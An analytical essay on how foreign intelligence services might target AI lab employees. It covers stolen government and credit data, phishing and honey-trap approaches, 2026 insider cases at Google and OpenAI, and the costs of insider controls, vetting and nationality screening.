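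A young researcher whose mother held a clearance may appear in the mother's OPM file. After twelve years, that entry is of little use except to show the family tie. The Equifax data remains more useful in one respect, because Social Security numbers rarely change. An analyst could still use one to match someone who was 19 in 2017 to a newer file.

### Newer data

Lawfully sold data fills much of the gap. Ji Chaoqun bought reports on scientists for the MSS from websites, and similar sites could sell one on a lab employee who arrived in 2020, once that person had built up a record of addresses and phone numbers. Such a report would not include the admissions about drugs, debts or mental health found on the clearance form.

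For an intruder, a person's own email would be a better source of details like those. Proofpoint's *Hallucinating Credibility* (2026) describes how TA419, a China-aligned group, impersonated people to reach American specialists in AI policy. In July 2026 the group posed as a former White House science official and a foreign policy expert, and sent friendly proposals to work together, such as an invitation to join an advisory committee. It also posed as a senior Anthropic employee and asked a think tank analyst for comments on the military use of Claude. Recipients who were deceived were led to a fake login page that collected their passwords, according to ITPro's *Chinese hackers impersonate leading AI figures to harvest credentials*.

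The people TA419 wrote to worked at think tanks, universities and law firms, not at AI labs. Proofpoint thinks the group wanted to learn about American policy, and nobody has reported that it searched the mailboxes for personal secrets. But in 2024 Proofpoint had identified a different group that targeted AI company staff. Axios' *Artificial intelligence experts are under cyberattack* reported that fewer than ten people tied to one leading American AI organisation got that group's emails in May. Because the list was so short, the senders had probably picked each person by job, which they could have learned from a public profile.

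Personnel or contractor records stolen from an AI lab would be more useful to an intelligence recruiter than the OPM and Equifax files together, because they would be up to date and cover the people the recruiter wants to target.

### A lab researcher compared with a clearance holder

Some of an AI lab's secrets are short enough to memorise. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in March 2025 that foreign governments were mainly after specific algorithmic knowledge, sometimes only a few lines of code, according to Techzine's *Anthropic CEO warns of Chinese spying on AI companies*. An engineer can repeat a few lines of code in person without leaving a trace on the company's network. Trained models are too large to memorise.

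Some lab staff may also be able to see what customers type into a chatbot, which would interest a government hunting its critics. Saudi Arabia used insiders at Twitter to look for critics. Courthouse News' *Judge May Free Ex-Twitter Worker in Saudi Spying Case* reported that prosecutors accused one of them, Ali Alzabarah, of looking up 6,000 users between May and November 2015. He left for Saudi Arabia, and no jury has heard the case against him.

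Money tempts researchers less reliably than it tempts civil servants. The sums that Chinese recruiters usually pay for a report would hardly tempt someone with shares in a company that hopes to be worth more than $1 trillion on the stock market. States can pay much more, and prosecutors said Saudi Arabia gave Ahmad Abouammo, a Twitter employee whom a jury later convicted, $300,000 and a luxury watch. But a well-paid engineer may find the chance to run a company or a national research programme more appealing than cash, and credit files don't show who would accept such an offer.

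Debt can still be used to target other people who work in the building. Mint reported that OpenAI tells employees to wipe their whiteboards in case somebody has compromised the kitchen or cleaning staff. A cleaner who has lived in the United States for thirty years is also more likely than a young researcher to be in the Equifax data.

AI researchers are easier to find than most clearance holders. Many publish under their own names, speak at conferences and list their employers online, so an intelligence recruiter doesn't need a stolen list to learn who has access. Hiding their work, as clearance holders should, would make it hard for researchers to build a reputation.

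A large share of researchers have family abroad. The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 cited figures from the think tank MacroPolo showing that 38 percent of the top AI researchers working in the United States came from China and 37 percent were American. Antena 3 also presented the Chinese figure as a share of the laboratories' employees, which is a different group. China can find the family of someone who grew up in Shanghai without OPM's files, so being absent from the American files doesn't protect such a researcher. The same is true of colleagues from Saudi Arabia or Russia.

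Lab staff also change jobs often, and each move gives them a legitimate reason to discuss their work with outsiders. In July 2026 Apple sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI had got confidential information from job candidates and asked some of them to bring physical parts of Apple products. An amended complaint in November alleges the theft of at least 481 trade secrets, and the disputed material includes data on employees' pay, according to JawaPos' *Apple Tuduh OpenAI Curi 481 Rahasia Dagang untuk Bangun Bisnis Perangkat Keras* (2026). OpenAI denies having or wanting Apple's secrets and has countersued. If Apple is right, an ordinary job interview can reveal as much as one with a spy's fake consultancy, and a list of salaries would show any recruiter which employees they could attract with higher pay.

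A government adjudicator can clear an applicant who has admitted something embarrassing, but an AI lab has no real equivalent of that decision. Randy Watt, whose firm assesses security threats for companies, told the Wall Street Journal that intruders may be looking for technical information and also for personal secrets to use in blackmail.

In November 2026 [name], the chief executive of [company], admitted to an extramarital affair after allegations about a relationship with a suspected Chinese spy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How China created a spy network in California* (2026). [Name] told congressional leaders that he did not believe the woman was a spy, and China's foreign ministry called the claim "purely unsubstantiated", according to IANS's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026). Neither account mentions a threat to expose him, but someone could make such a threat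 while an affair is secret, whether or not the other person is a spy.

### The engineer who copied Google's files

The most firmly established case of 2026 is that of Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer whom a federal jury in San Francisco convicted on 29 January of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. The Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets to benefit China* (2026) reports trial evidence that he uploaded more than 2,000 pages about Google's AI systems to a personal account while secretly working with two Chinese technology companies. The FBI called his conviction the first on AI-related economic espionage charges.

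Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions on 20 August, less than seven months after the January verdict, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He ruled that the evidence could not prove beyond reasonable doubt that, when uploading the files, Ding knew or intended that he would benefit the Chinese government. The trade secret convictions stand, though Ding is appealing. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that the State Department has also sanctioned his business network. Those sanctions are a decision by officials and don't restore the espionage convictions. Some later news stories, including one from IANS in December, report the January verdict without mentioning the August ruling.

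Ding seems to have needed little recruiting. He began uploading files in May 2022, and the Chinese company Rongshu offered him the job of chief technology officer several months later, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. In 2023 he founded his own company in China, then applied to a government-backed programme for technical talent. He was looking for investors, and published accounts of him include no debt or family threat that a stolen file would have helped someone exploit.

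The sentence was one day short of 12 months. Judge Chhabria thought the standard range of zero to six months was too low for what he called a brazen effort, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. The law allows up to ten years for each trade secret count, so a judge could be harsher in another case. But Kevin Mallory, who sold classified documents to a Chinese officer, got 20 years. A lab employee who takes the company's secrets may risk far less than a clearance holder who takes the government's, unless prosecutors can prove a link to a foreign state.

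### The recording device at OpenAI

Prosecutors allege that in September 2026 Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi citizen who worked as an engineer at OpenAI, hid a recording device, wrapped in toilet paper, behind a television in a conference room that executives used. The FBI arrested him in early October. Prosecutors have not yet proved the allegation, and he has pleaded not guilty to the only charge, intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison.

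Judge Alex Tse first kept the engineer in custody as a flight risk, according to AFP's *US judge orders engineer held without bail in OpenAI recording device case* (2026). Tse released him on a $1 million bond in late November, and the trial should begin in January, according to The National's *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (2026). Prosecutors then asked the court to jail him again because of his extensive ties to Saudi Arabia, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*. The court set a hearing on that request for 3 December.

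Prosecutors have not charged Alfozan with acting for a foreign government. In October they wrote that he might have wanted to improve his own business prospects, help a foreign government, or both. Investigators found hundreds of audio files on his computer, including recordings of dozens of OpenAI meetings, one of them with representatives of a foreign government, according to the Italian news site Key4biz. Prosecutors also say he opened a folder called "Saudi Gov Docs" and used an internal tool to ask about the company's meetings with a Saudi ministry and a Saudi state AI company, according to UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody*.

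His lawyer wrote in a court filing that prosecutors had acknowledged finding no new evidence of trade secret theft or of work as an unregistered Saudi agent. OpenAI said it had seen no sign of improper access to its models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), its source code or customer data. If the prosecution's account of the recordings is right, they would still be serious, because executives may discuss plans in meetings and never write them down.

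Prosecutors say an unnamed member of the Saudi royal family tried several times in WhatsApp messages to recruit Alfozan for an AI project in Saudi Arabia, and wrote that the kingdom needed him more than the United States did, according to AFP's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*. Prosecutors have not publicly shown that these messages led to the recordings. Governments are free to offer engineers jobs, and many do, but a private employer may never hear of the offers. A clearance applicant would have had to list a close foreign contact like this on the SF-86, and an investigator could then have asked about the job offers.

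The Saudi consulate offered to pay Alfozan's bail and to refuse him travel documents. The offer could reflect unusual official interest in him, or it could be the help a rich state gives a citizen in jail.

### Approaches by strangers

The best-described approach of 2026 targeted an engineer in Google's AI division, who spoke anonymously to the New York Times for a report of 2 December. A woman started talking to him at a gym in New York. She claimed to come from a small town near where he grew up and to share his interest in climbing. He turned down an invitation to dinner, but met her again the next day near his hotel. He reported her to Google's security team, who later told him she was most likely a spy. A second person confirmed his account to the newspaper.

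Of everything in these reports, her claims about herself come closest to suggesting that someone had studied a target's personal data. If she had prepared, she needed to know his home town, his hobby and where he was staying. The home town could have come from old addresses in a credit or clearance file. The hobby more probably came from social media or from watching him, and no file from 2017 could have shown where he was staying in 2026. A person who could find out the hobby and the hotel could probably find out the home town in the same way. She may also have been telling the truth about herself. Google has not published its reasons for suspecting her, and nobody has announced charges.

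A member of Google's security team estimated that suspected honey traps, in which someone uses romance or sex to get at secrets, had nearly doubled over the past year. Key4biz adds that many of them involved staff in the AI division. The estimate comes from one person, has no starting number, and covers suspected rather than confirmed cases. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all issued new advice to staff in 2026 about strangers at industry events and in hotel bars, and such advice would by itself lead staff to report more. Suppose 50 suspicious strangers approach a company's employees every year. If staff report ten of them one year and, after a warning, twenty the next, reports double while the number of approaches stays the same.

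The number of suspicious contacts reported can be a misleading measure of foreign interest. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which oversees security at companies that do classified work, identified about 2,900 incidents in the 2025 fiscal year in which foreigners sought sensitive information or technology, up from more than 2,700 in its previous report. Over the same period, reports of suspicious contacts fell from about 32,000 to just over 22,000. The rate therefore rose from roughly one incident for every 12 reports to one for every eight.

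These figures cover cleared contractors and universities across every field. They would not include an AI researcher whose employer does no classified work, so the rise of about 7 percent is weak evidence about AI labs.

Other accounts of honey traps rest on less evidence. Mint's *China, Russia using ‘attractive’ women to spy on Silicon Valley professionals* cites a 2025 interview in which James Mulvenon, an espionage specialist, described a sharp rise in LinkedIn requests to him from attractive young Chinese women. He is a plausible target, but some of the requests may have come from ordinary fraudsters. The widely repeated story of a spy who brought a child to a playground to befriend an OpenAI employee is a hypothetical scenario from the company's training.

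In October 2026 the authorities arrested a man whom they accuse of following and frightening an employee of Palantir, a company that makes data analysis software. Investigators say he was acting on the Russian government's instructions, to punish Palantir's staff for the company's support of Ukraine. If so, the aim was to intimidate rather than to steal secrets, but the preparation is much the same, because someone has to choose an employee and find out where she goes.

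None of the reports on these approaches links any of them to OPM, Equifax or other stolen bulk data. Mark Trott, who spent more than ten years in counterintelligence at the FBI's San Francisco office and now works for a security company, came closest. He said that spies search confidential documents and social media to build a profile of their target, according to World Journal's *矽谷籠罩間諜陰霾 AI大廠發出警告*, but he did not say which documents or give an example. The Google engineer knew that the woman had mentioned a town and a hobby, but he could not tell how she had chosen them.

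### How many spies there might be

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. In a podcast interview soon afterward, he said he was 90 percent certain that China already had spies at both companies. NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI* called this an "explosive revelation". He offered no evidence, according to UDN's *Anthropic前研究員警告：中國在美國兩大AI巨頭安插間諜*. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, called the claim irresponsible.

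Coxon was more careful than the headlines. He named nobody, rejected stereotypes about Chinese colleagues and said he did not want a witch hunt, according to Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de OpenAI y Anthropic dijo estar “90% seguro”* (2026). He also said that people inside the companies talk about the subject, sometimes as a joke. But his job was training models, which gave him no special knowledge of espionage, and colleagues' talk is weak evidence because they may all be repeating the same guess.

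Amodei said in 2025 that he assumed spies had already had some success against American AI companies. Watt said, "Catching one guy means there are half a dozen out there." Holden Triplett, the former National Security Council official who now runs a security consultancy, says there are more than 1,000 intelligence personnel in Silicon Valley. All three men have relevant experience, but none has explained how he reached his view, and Watt and Triplett sell protection against the threat they describe.

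Coxon's number could be right even if more than 99.9 percent of the staff were loyal. If two companies had 5,000 employees each, and one person in 1,700 secretly worked for China, each company would have about three spies on average. The chance that both had at least one would be about 90 percent, assuming each employee's loyalty is independent of everyone else's.

Triolo's objection also makes sense on those numbers. Suppose that 1,000 of the 5,000 people at one company grew up in China and that all three spies are among them. A manager who treated the whole group as suspects would be wrong about 997 people and still not know which three to watch.

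## Protecting staff, and what protection costs

The government's main help for the victims of the OPM theft was credit monitoring and identity theft insurance. OPM first offered three years of cover, with up to $1 million of insurance. In a 2017 spending law, Congress required at least ten years and $5 million. Nextgov/FCW's *10 years after OPM data breach, identity protection benefits for affected feds* (2026) reported in May that OPM had told people their cover would end exactly ten years after they enrolled, and that the agency planned to close the whole programme on 30 September 2026.

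OPM had considered an extension but decided against it because of the cost and "the very low level of claims in recent years". Its two contracts for the service were together worth up to $756 million, or about $34 for each of the 22.1 million victims. GAO criticised the agency for buying more insurance than people were likely to need. A 2022 settlement of the victims' lawsuit set aside $63 million for those who could show that the breach had cost them money, but the government paid only $4.8 million, to just over 5,000 people (about one victim in 4,400), and kept the rest. The low number fits the doubts about whether the breach led to fraud, although some people with real losses may have been unable to prove which theft caused them.

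In August, Senator Mark Warner and Delegate Eleanor Holmes Norton proposed lifetime identity protection for victims of the OPM breach (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Lawmakers propose giving 2015 OPM breach victims identity protection for life*). Similar bills had failed before, and there is no report that Congress passed this one before the September deadline. Equifax agreed in 2019 to pay at least $575 million to settle with federal and state authorities, and some of that money went on credit monitoring.

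### Why credit monitoring does not stop a spy

A credit monitoring company watches a customer's credit file and sends an alert when somebody applies for a loan or card in the customer's name. Identity theft insurance then pays to repair the damage. The U.S. Office of Personnel Management said its policy covered identity theft from any source, with no deductible. Both services help only when the thief tries to get money. If an intelligence officer reads in a stolen clearance form that an engineer has gambling debts and a brother in Guangdong, the engineer gets no alert, because the officer does not apply for credit in the engineer's name.

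Supporters of lifetime cover base their case partly on the threat from spies. DiMolfetta points out that a junior employee's file could become far more valuable if that person later moves to a more sensitive job. That is a good reason to worry about espionage for decades, but lifetime monitoring would still only catch fraud. The bill would also let agencies reimburse staff for services that remove their personal details from the internet. This fits the threat better because it would make staff somewhat harder to find and study.

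The government was still offering breach victims credit monitoring in 2026. Between October 2025 and July 2026, intruders reached unencrypted files at the Defense Manpower Data Center, which keeps the Pentagon's personnel data. Help Net Security's *Pentagon breach exposes personal data of more than 3 million people* (2026) put the number affected at 2.76 million living and 294,000 deceased people. Some of the files paired Social Security numbers with contact details and military job specialties, which could help a recruiter choose whom to approach. The Pentagon said it had no sign of misuse. It offered victims 12 months of credit monitoring through IDX, the company that had served victims of the OPM breach, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Database Breach Exposes Personal Information of More Than 3 Million* (2026).

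The intelligence agencies responded to the OPM theft by changing how they screened applicants, as Douglas Wise described, and this was better suited to countering espionage. In 2019 the Defense Department took over most background investigations from OPM. Neither change could make the stolen records less useful against the people already in them.

### Less to steal and less to buy

Deleting records sooner limits the damage from a theft. A company that collects 2,000 background files a year exposes 20,000 to an intruder if it keeps each for ten years, and 2,000 if it keeps each for one. OPM is the best evidence for this measure, because X2 could copy some fourteen years of files in one summer. But early deletion also prevents investigators from comparing what someone says today with what they said eight years ago.

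The journalist Erich Wagner (2026) reports in *Lawmakers again raise alarm over OPM’s health records collection plan* that OPM wants to add to the data it holds by collecting health insurance claims on federal workers and their families and storing them for 30 years. He writes that Senate Democrats warned the plan could expose staff to another breach. The 2008 clearance form let applicants leave out some marital and grief counselling, but insurance claims could reveal it.

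The United States also limits the sale of personal data to foreign adversaries. According to the Justice Department's *Data Security*, the rule took effect on 8 April 2025, and its audit and reporting duties followed in October. The rule applies to China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela, and to "covered persons", who include people living in those countries or working for their companies. Data brokers may not sell them sensitive data on Americans in bulk. An American company that gives them access to such data through a job, a supply contract or an investment must meet federal security requirements and pay for an independent audit every year.

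The regulation's threshold for bulk data depends on the kind of data. For genomes it can be as low as 100 people (Anderson, Lim and Haylamaz, 2026, *Act before the notice arrives*). For ordinary personal identifiers it is 100,000, so a list of 5,000 AI lab employees would fall well below it. Data linked to current or former government employees has no threshold.

The rule would probably not have stopped Ji Chaoqun from buying background reports for the MSS. He was in Chicago, and nine reports are far too few to count as bulk data. The stricter terms for government-related data might have applied to some of the nine scientists, but the websites' operators could not have known who the real customer was. The rule is better suited to stopping a Chinese company from openly buying the location histories of a million phones. It disrupts a spy service's efforts to gather and combine data, but it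 does not affect files the service has already stolen.

The possible penalties for breaking the rule are large enough to matter to a broker. The civil fine is up to $377,700 or twice the value of the deal, whichever is more, and a deliberate violation carries up to 20 years in prison. Anderson and colleagues, who advise companies on the rule, call enforcement "active", but they name no company that the Justice Department has penalised. They do describe private lawsuits. American wiretapping law lets a website pass on a user's communications if one party has consented, unless the purpose is to commit a crime or another legal wrong. Plaintiffs argue that sending data to a listed country in breach of the rule is such a wrong. In June 2026 a federal court in Illinois let one of these suits, against the advertising company Index Exchange, go ahead.

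### First contact and travel

Training is meant to disrupt attempts to approach staff. Mint reported that OpenAI tells staff not to wear the company's logo outside the office and to use screen filters on public transport, and that it repeats such advice on Slack. In some sessions, trainers tell a story in which a foreign intelligence service sent a blonde woman with champagne to an American diplomat's hotel room in Russia. When he declined, it sent a redhead and then a young man.

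The former FBI agent Eric O'Neill advises watching for repeated questions about sensitive work, insistence on meeting influential colleagues, and encouragement to keep the friendship secret, according to Amar Ujala's *एआई कंपनियों में जासूसों की बढ़ी मांग* (2026). Secrecy is probably the most useful sign, because curious people at a party also ask about work and want introductions.

There is little evidence on how well such training works. The Google engineer who reported the woman from his gym is an encouraging example, but nobody has said whether a course prompted him or whether she was a spy. Training also produces false alarms, and a security team has to be willing to receive them. If it treats harmless reports as a nuisance, employees may stop making reports.

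Travel needs separate precautions because a foreign government has the most power over people while they are on its territory. Kevin Mallory met his Chinese contact in Shanghai, and the translators whom China reportedly tried to recruit were visiting their families. A company can lend travellers an empty laptop and phone, so that officials who copy them get very little. It can also ask for the itinerary in advance and talk to the employee afterwards about anyone who seemed too interested. An empty laptop does not protect an employee if the police put pressure on a parent. Banning family visits would be hard on loyal staff, and some would go secretly, which someone could then use against them.

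### Limiting what one person can take

Some approaches to staff will succeed, so a company also has to limit what a single insider can reach. Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024) quotes John Carlin, a former Justice Department official, who advised AI companies to start by listing their sensitive data and who has access to it. He had found that some smaller companies had not thought about the threat from insiders. Making such a list costs little, and regional FBI offices will brief companies on the threats they face.

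The company can then restrict each project to the people who work on it, require a second person's approval to copy a trained model, and set off an alarm when somebody takes much more than the job requires. Prosecutors accuse Ali Alzabarah, the former Twitter employee, of looking up 6,000 users in about six months, which is more than 30 a day. Linwei Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages from Google. An alarm that compared each man's activity with his duties could have flagged both. These measures work whether the insider acts for money, under threat or on his own initiative, and they don't require the company to know anything about his private life.

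These measures work less well against someone who memorises a few lines of code. Researchers also learn from colleagues on other projects, so strictly separating projects slows the work the company is trying to protect. Brandon Pugh of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told Axios that "there really is no perfect solution", short of watching employees constantly on camera.

### Making it safe to ask for help

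An employee whose family is under threat has to decide whether to tell the company. Suppose she believes she has a 40 percent chance of losing her job if she reports the threat, and a 10 percent chance of getting caught if she hands over one harmless-looking document. Fear for her job then gives her a reason to keep quiet, even if she doesn't want to help the people threatening her. Better detection might raise her chance of getting caught to 20 percent. The company has more direct control over the risk to her job, because it decides what happens to people who report threats.

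An employer could promise in writing that nobody will lose pay or position for reporting that someone is pressuring them. If necessary, it could move an employee who reports pressure away from sensitive work for a time. It could also pay for a lawyer who does not answer to her manager, since she may be afraid that she has already committed a crime. If her visa depends on her job, the promise has to cover that too. The security clearance system already rewards voluntary disclosure in much the same way.

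A company cannot protect an employee's mother in Shanghai, and it can't promise complete secrecy, since a court may demand its records. The scheme would also lose its value as soon as one employee lost their job a month after reporting a threat. No published account of the labs' precautions describes such a scheme, so there is no record to judge it by. It is still the only measure here aimed at the person under threat. According to Folha de S.Paulo's *Empresas do Vale do Silício reforçam segurança após casos de espionagem chinesa* (2024), Bill Priestap, a former head of counterintelligence at the FBI, has said that someone with ties to certain countries may be open to exploitation without wanting to harm their employer. An employee in that position has a reason to accept help.

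### What the government and the labs have begun

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a directive on AI and national security. It gives the defence and energy secretaries and the heads of two intelligence bodies 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing" companies to help secure the most advanced American AI. The partnerships "may include" sharing threat intelligence, testing defences together and "assisting with personnel vetting". Companies are free to decline, as the law firm Crowell & Moring points out in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026).

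The directive's 120-day deadline passed on 3 October. Four days earlier, the White House had announced an executive order on "super intelligence" and an accord with the industry (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). But no public account describes a company receiving help with vetting. Agencies may have arranged it quietly, or they could have met the deadline without it, because the directive only lists vetting as something a partnership may include. In November, the first policy response to the scandal over a chief executive's affair with an alleged Chinese spy was a rule on AI chip exports (Dille, 2026, *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*), which does not protect staff from being approached by spies.

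The directive doesn't specify what help with vetting would involve. An agency could advise a company on what to ask applicants, or check their names against intelligence that the company cannot see. Checking names would be more valuable, because the government may be the only one that knows, for example, that the consultancy on an applicant's CV is a front for the MSS.

The companies have been hiring their own specialists. Anthropic hired 33 people for counterintelligence work in 2026 up to mid-November, compared with 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024, according to data from the hiring tracker Revelio Labs that Reuters compiled and Amar Ujala published. OpenAI hired 22, up from nine, and the chip designer Nvidia hired 16. CzechCrunch's *Nejžádanější profese ve světě umělé inteligence* (2026) gives the same counts. Some of the increase may reflect overall growth, since the labs have quickly added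 thousands of other employees.

Most of these jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000, according to *Help wanted*, The Straits Times' reprint of the Reuters report. Anthropic's 33 hires would therefore cost it about $7 million to $17 million a year, which is little for a company of its size. The hiring also hurts the public, because the experienced people come largely from government and are in short supply. Some of these former officials are probably in the stolen OPM files, which would make them more exposed than the researchers they advise.

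Security staff have limited power over executives. "Security teams don't have a veto", the recruiter Kathy Lavinder told Reuters. Aernout Reijmer, a former security chief at the Dutch chip equipment maker ASML, guessed that 90 percent of companies completely ignore the risk that a spy might ensnare an executive.

### The vetting file

Better vetting would mean asking employees about debts, affairs, drug use and relatives abroad, and their answers would create a new set of records like those X2 copied from OPM. Thieves could also target whoever did the vetting, as they did with the contractors USIS and KeyPoint. In September 2026 the criminal group ShinyHunters claimed to have taken personal information from the FBI's jobs portal. MeriTalk reported that the FBI was still investigating whether the weakness was in its own system or a supplier's.

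The benefit has to be large enough to justify that risk, and the cases give reason to doubt that it is. Mallory and Jerry Chun Shing Lee had both passed the government's vetting for intelligence work, which is far stricter than anything a private employer could manage. A check at hiring also misses trouble that starts later, as Aviv Nahum told the Wall Street Journal. His company sells tools for detecting insiders, but Ding's case supports his point, since Ding began uploading Google's files when he already worked there.

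A company that still wants deeper vetting can limit what a thief could steal by asking only questions whose answers would change a decision. After the interview, it can record only the result, the date and the reviewer's name, and destroy the notes once any legal duty to keep them has ended. But once the notes are gone, nobody can check whether the employee lied or whether the reviewer treated applicants fairly.

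The company can keep any notes it must retain on storage with no connection to its network. Encryption helps if each file has its own key and two people must act together to open it, because no single account can then unlock everything. This answers the objection of OPM's director, who argued that encryption would have been useless against intruders with administrators' accounts.

Alternatively, the government could keep the file and tell the lab only whether it had found a problem. Thieves who broke into the lab would then find almost none of this information. But applicants who failed would not be told why, so they could not challenge the reasons, and the government would hold one collection covering the staff of every participating lab.

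Suppose five labs each keep 4,000 files, and each lab has a 2 percent chance per year of having all its files stolen. Together they will lose an average of 400 files a year. One shared collection of 20,000 files with the same 2 percent risk has the same average loss, but a single theft takes everything. Sharing reduces the expected loss only if the government protects the collection better than the labs would, even though a larger collection attracts more determined thieves. The OPM and Pentagon thefts are reasons to doubt that it would.

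People inside a government can also misuse its files. In October 2026 a federal judge in New York ruled that OPM had unlawfully given staff associated with the Department of Government Efficiency, a Trump administration cost-cutting body, "broad" access to personal data on millions of current and former federal workers (Smith 2026, *OPM's DOGE Data Access Was Unlawful, Judge Says*). An AI researcher asked to confide in a government vetting office could reasonably wonder who will be able to read the answers in five years.

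### Screening by nationality

Some people would rather screen staff for ties to particular countries, above all China. Mint reported that several Trump administration officials have called the employment of Chinese nationals at AI companies a national security weakness. The argument has some force, because China has power over employees' relatives who live there, its recruiters focus on people of Chinese descent, and it accounts for a large share of known economic espionage cases. Folha de S.Paulo reported that Google and OpenAI had tightened their staff screening by June 2024, and that there was concern about growing xenophobia in an industry with many skilled workers of Asian descent.

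Nationality is still a weak sign that any particular person is a spy. Suppose, with invented figures, that a group of labs employs 10,000 people, that 3,800 of them grew up in China, and that ten of the 10,000 secretly work for the Chinese government. Suppose also that the advocates of screening are right about where recruits come from, and that eight of the ten spies grew up in China.

| | Staff | Spies | Loyal employees for each spy |
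|---|---|---|---|
| Grew up in China | 3,800 | 8 | 474 |
| Grew up elsewhere | 6,200 | 2 | 3,099 |

A person from the first group is about six and a half times as likely to be a spy, but 99.8 percent of that group are loyal. On the scoring used for linking records, a random employee needs about ten points to reach even odds of being a spy, and growing up in China adds about one. That small increase could justify a cheap, harmless step such as offering a briefing to anyone with family in China, but it can't justify refusing someone a job.

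This kind of screening also misses people it should catch. All eight scientists in the first batch of reports Ji bought were US citizens, so a rule about Chinese nationals would have missed them all. A rule about birthplace or ancestry would have included them, but American employment law generally forbids employers to reject people for their national origin. Neither rule would have identified Mallory or Saudi Arabia's agents at Twitter. If the labs stopped hiring Chinese researchers, the MSS would have a reason to look for more people like Mallory.

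The Justice Department's China Initiative shows how a focus on one country can go wrong. The programme ran from November 2018 to February 2022 and was meant to fight economic espionage and the theft of trade secrets. But in several of its best-known cases, prosecutors accused academics of hiding Chinese funding or posts, not of spying. A judge acquitted Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee in 2021, and prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in January 2022. Matthew Olsen, the official who ended the programme, said he had not found that prejudice drove the prosecutors' decisions. But he accepted that grouping the cases under that name had helped create a harmful impression that the department treated people with ties to China differently. The department continued to prosecute Chinese espionage without the label.

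The labs would also lose a great deal of talent. MacroPolo estimates that 38 percent of top AI researchers in the United States come from China. It looked at researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022, and assigned them to the country where they took their first degree. The data are four years old and do not show citizenship, and many of those counted as Chinese may since have become Americans. Even so, a lab that turned such people away would give up more than a third of the field's strongest candidates. Some of them would go to work for its Chinese competitors and legally take what they knew with them.

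A fairer test would depend on what a job gives access to. For instance, a company could ask everyone who can copy a trained model whether any government or person has power over them or their family. An engineer from Riyadh or Ohio would get the same question as one from Shanghai. People could still lie. Honest answers would be sensitive, so the company should record only what it needs to arrange help.
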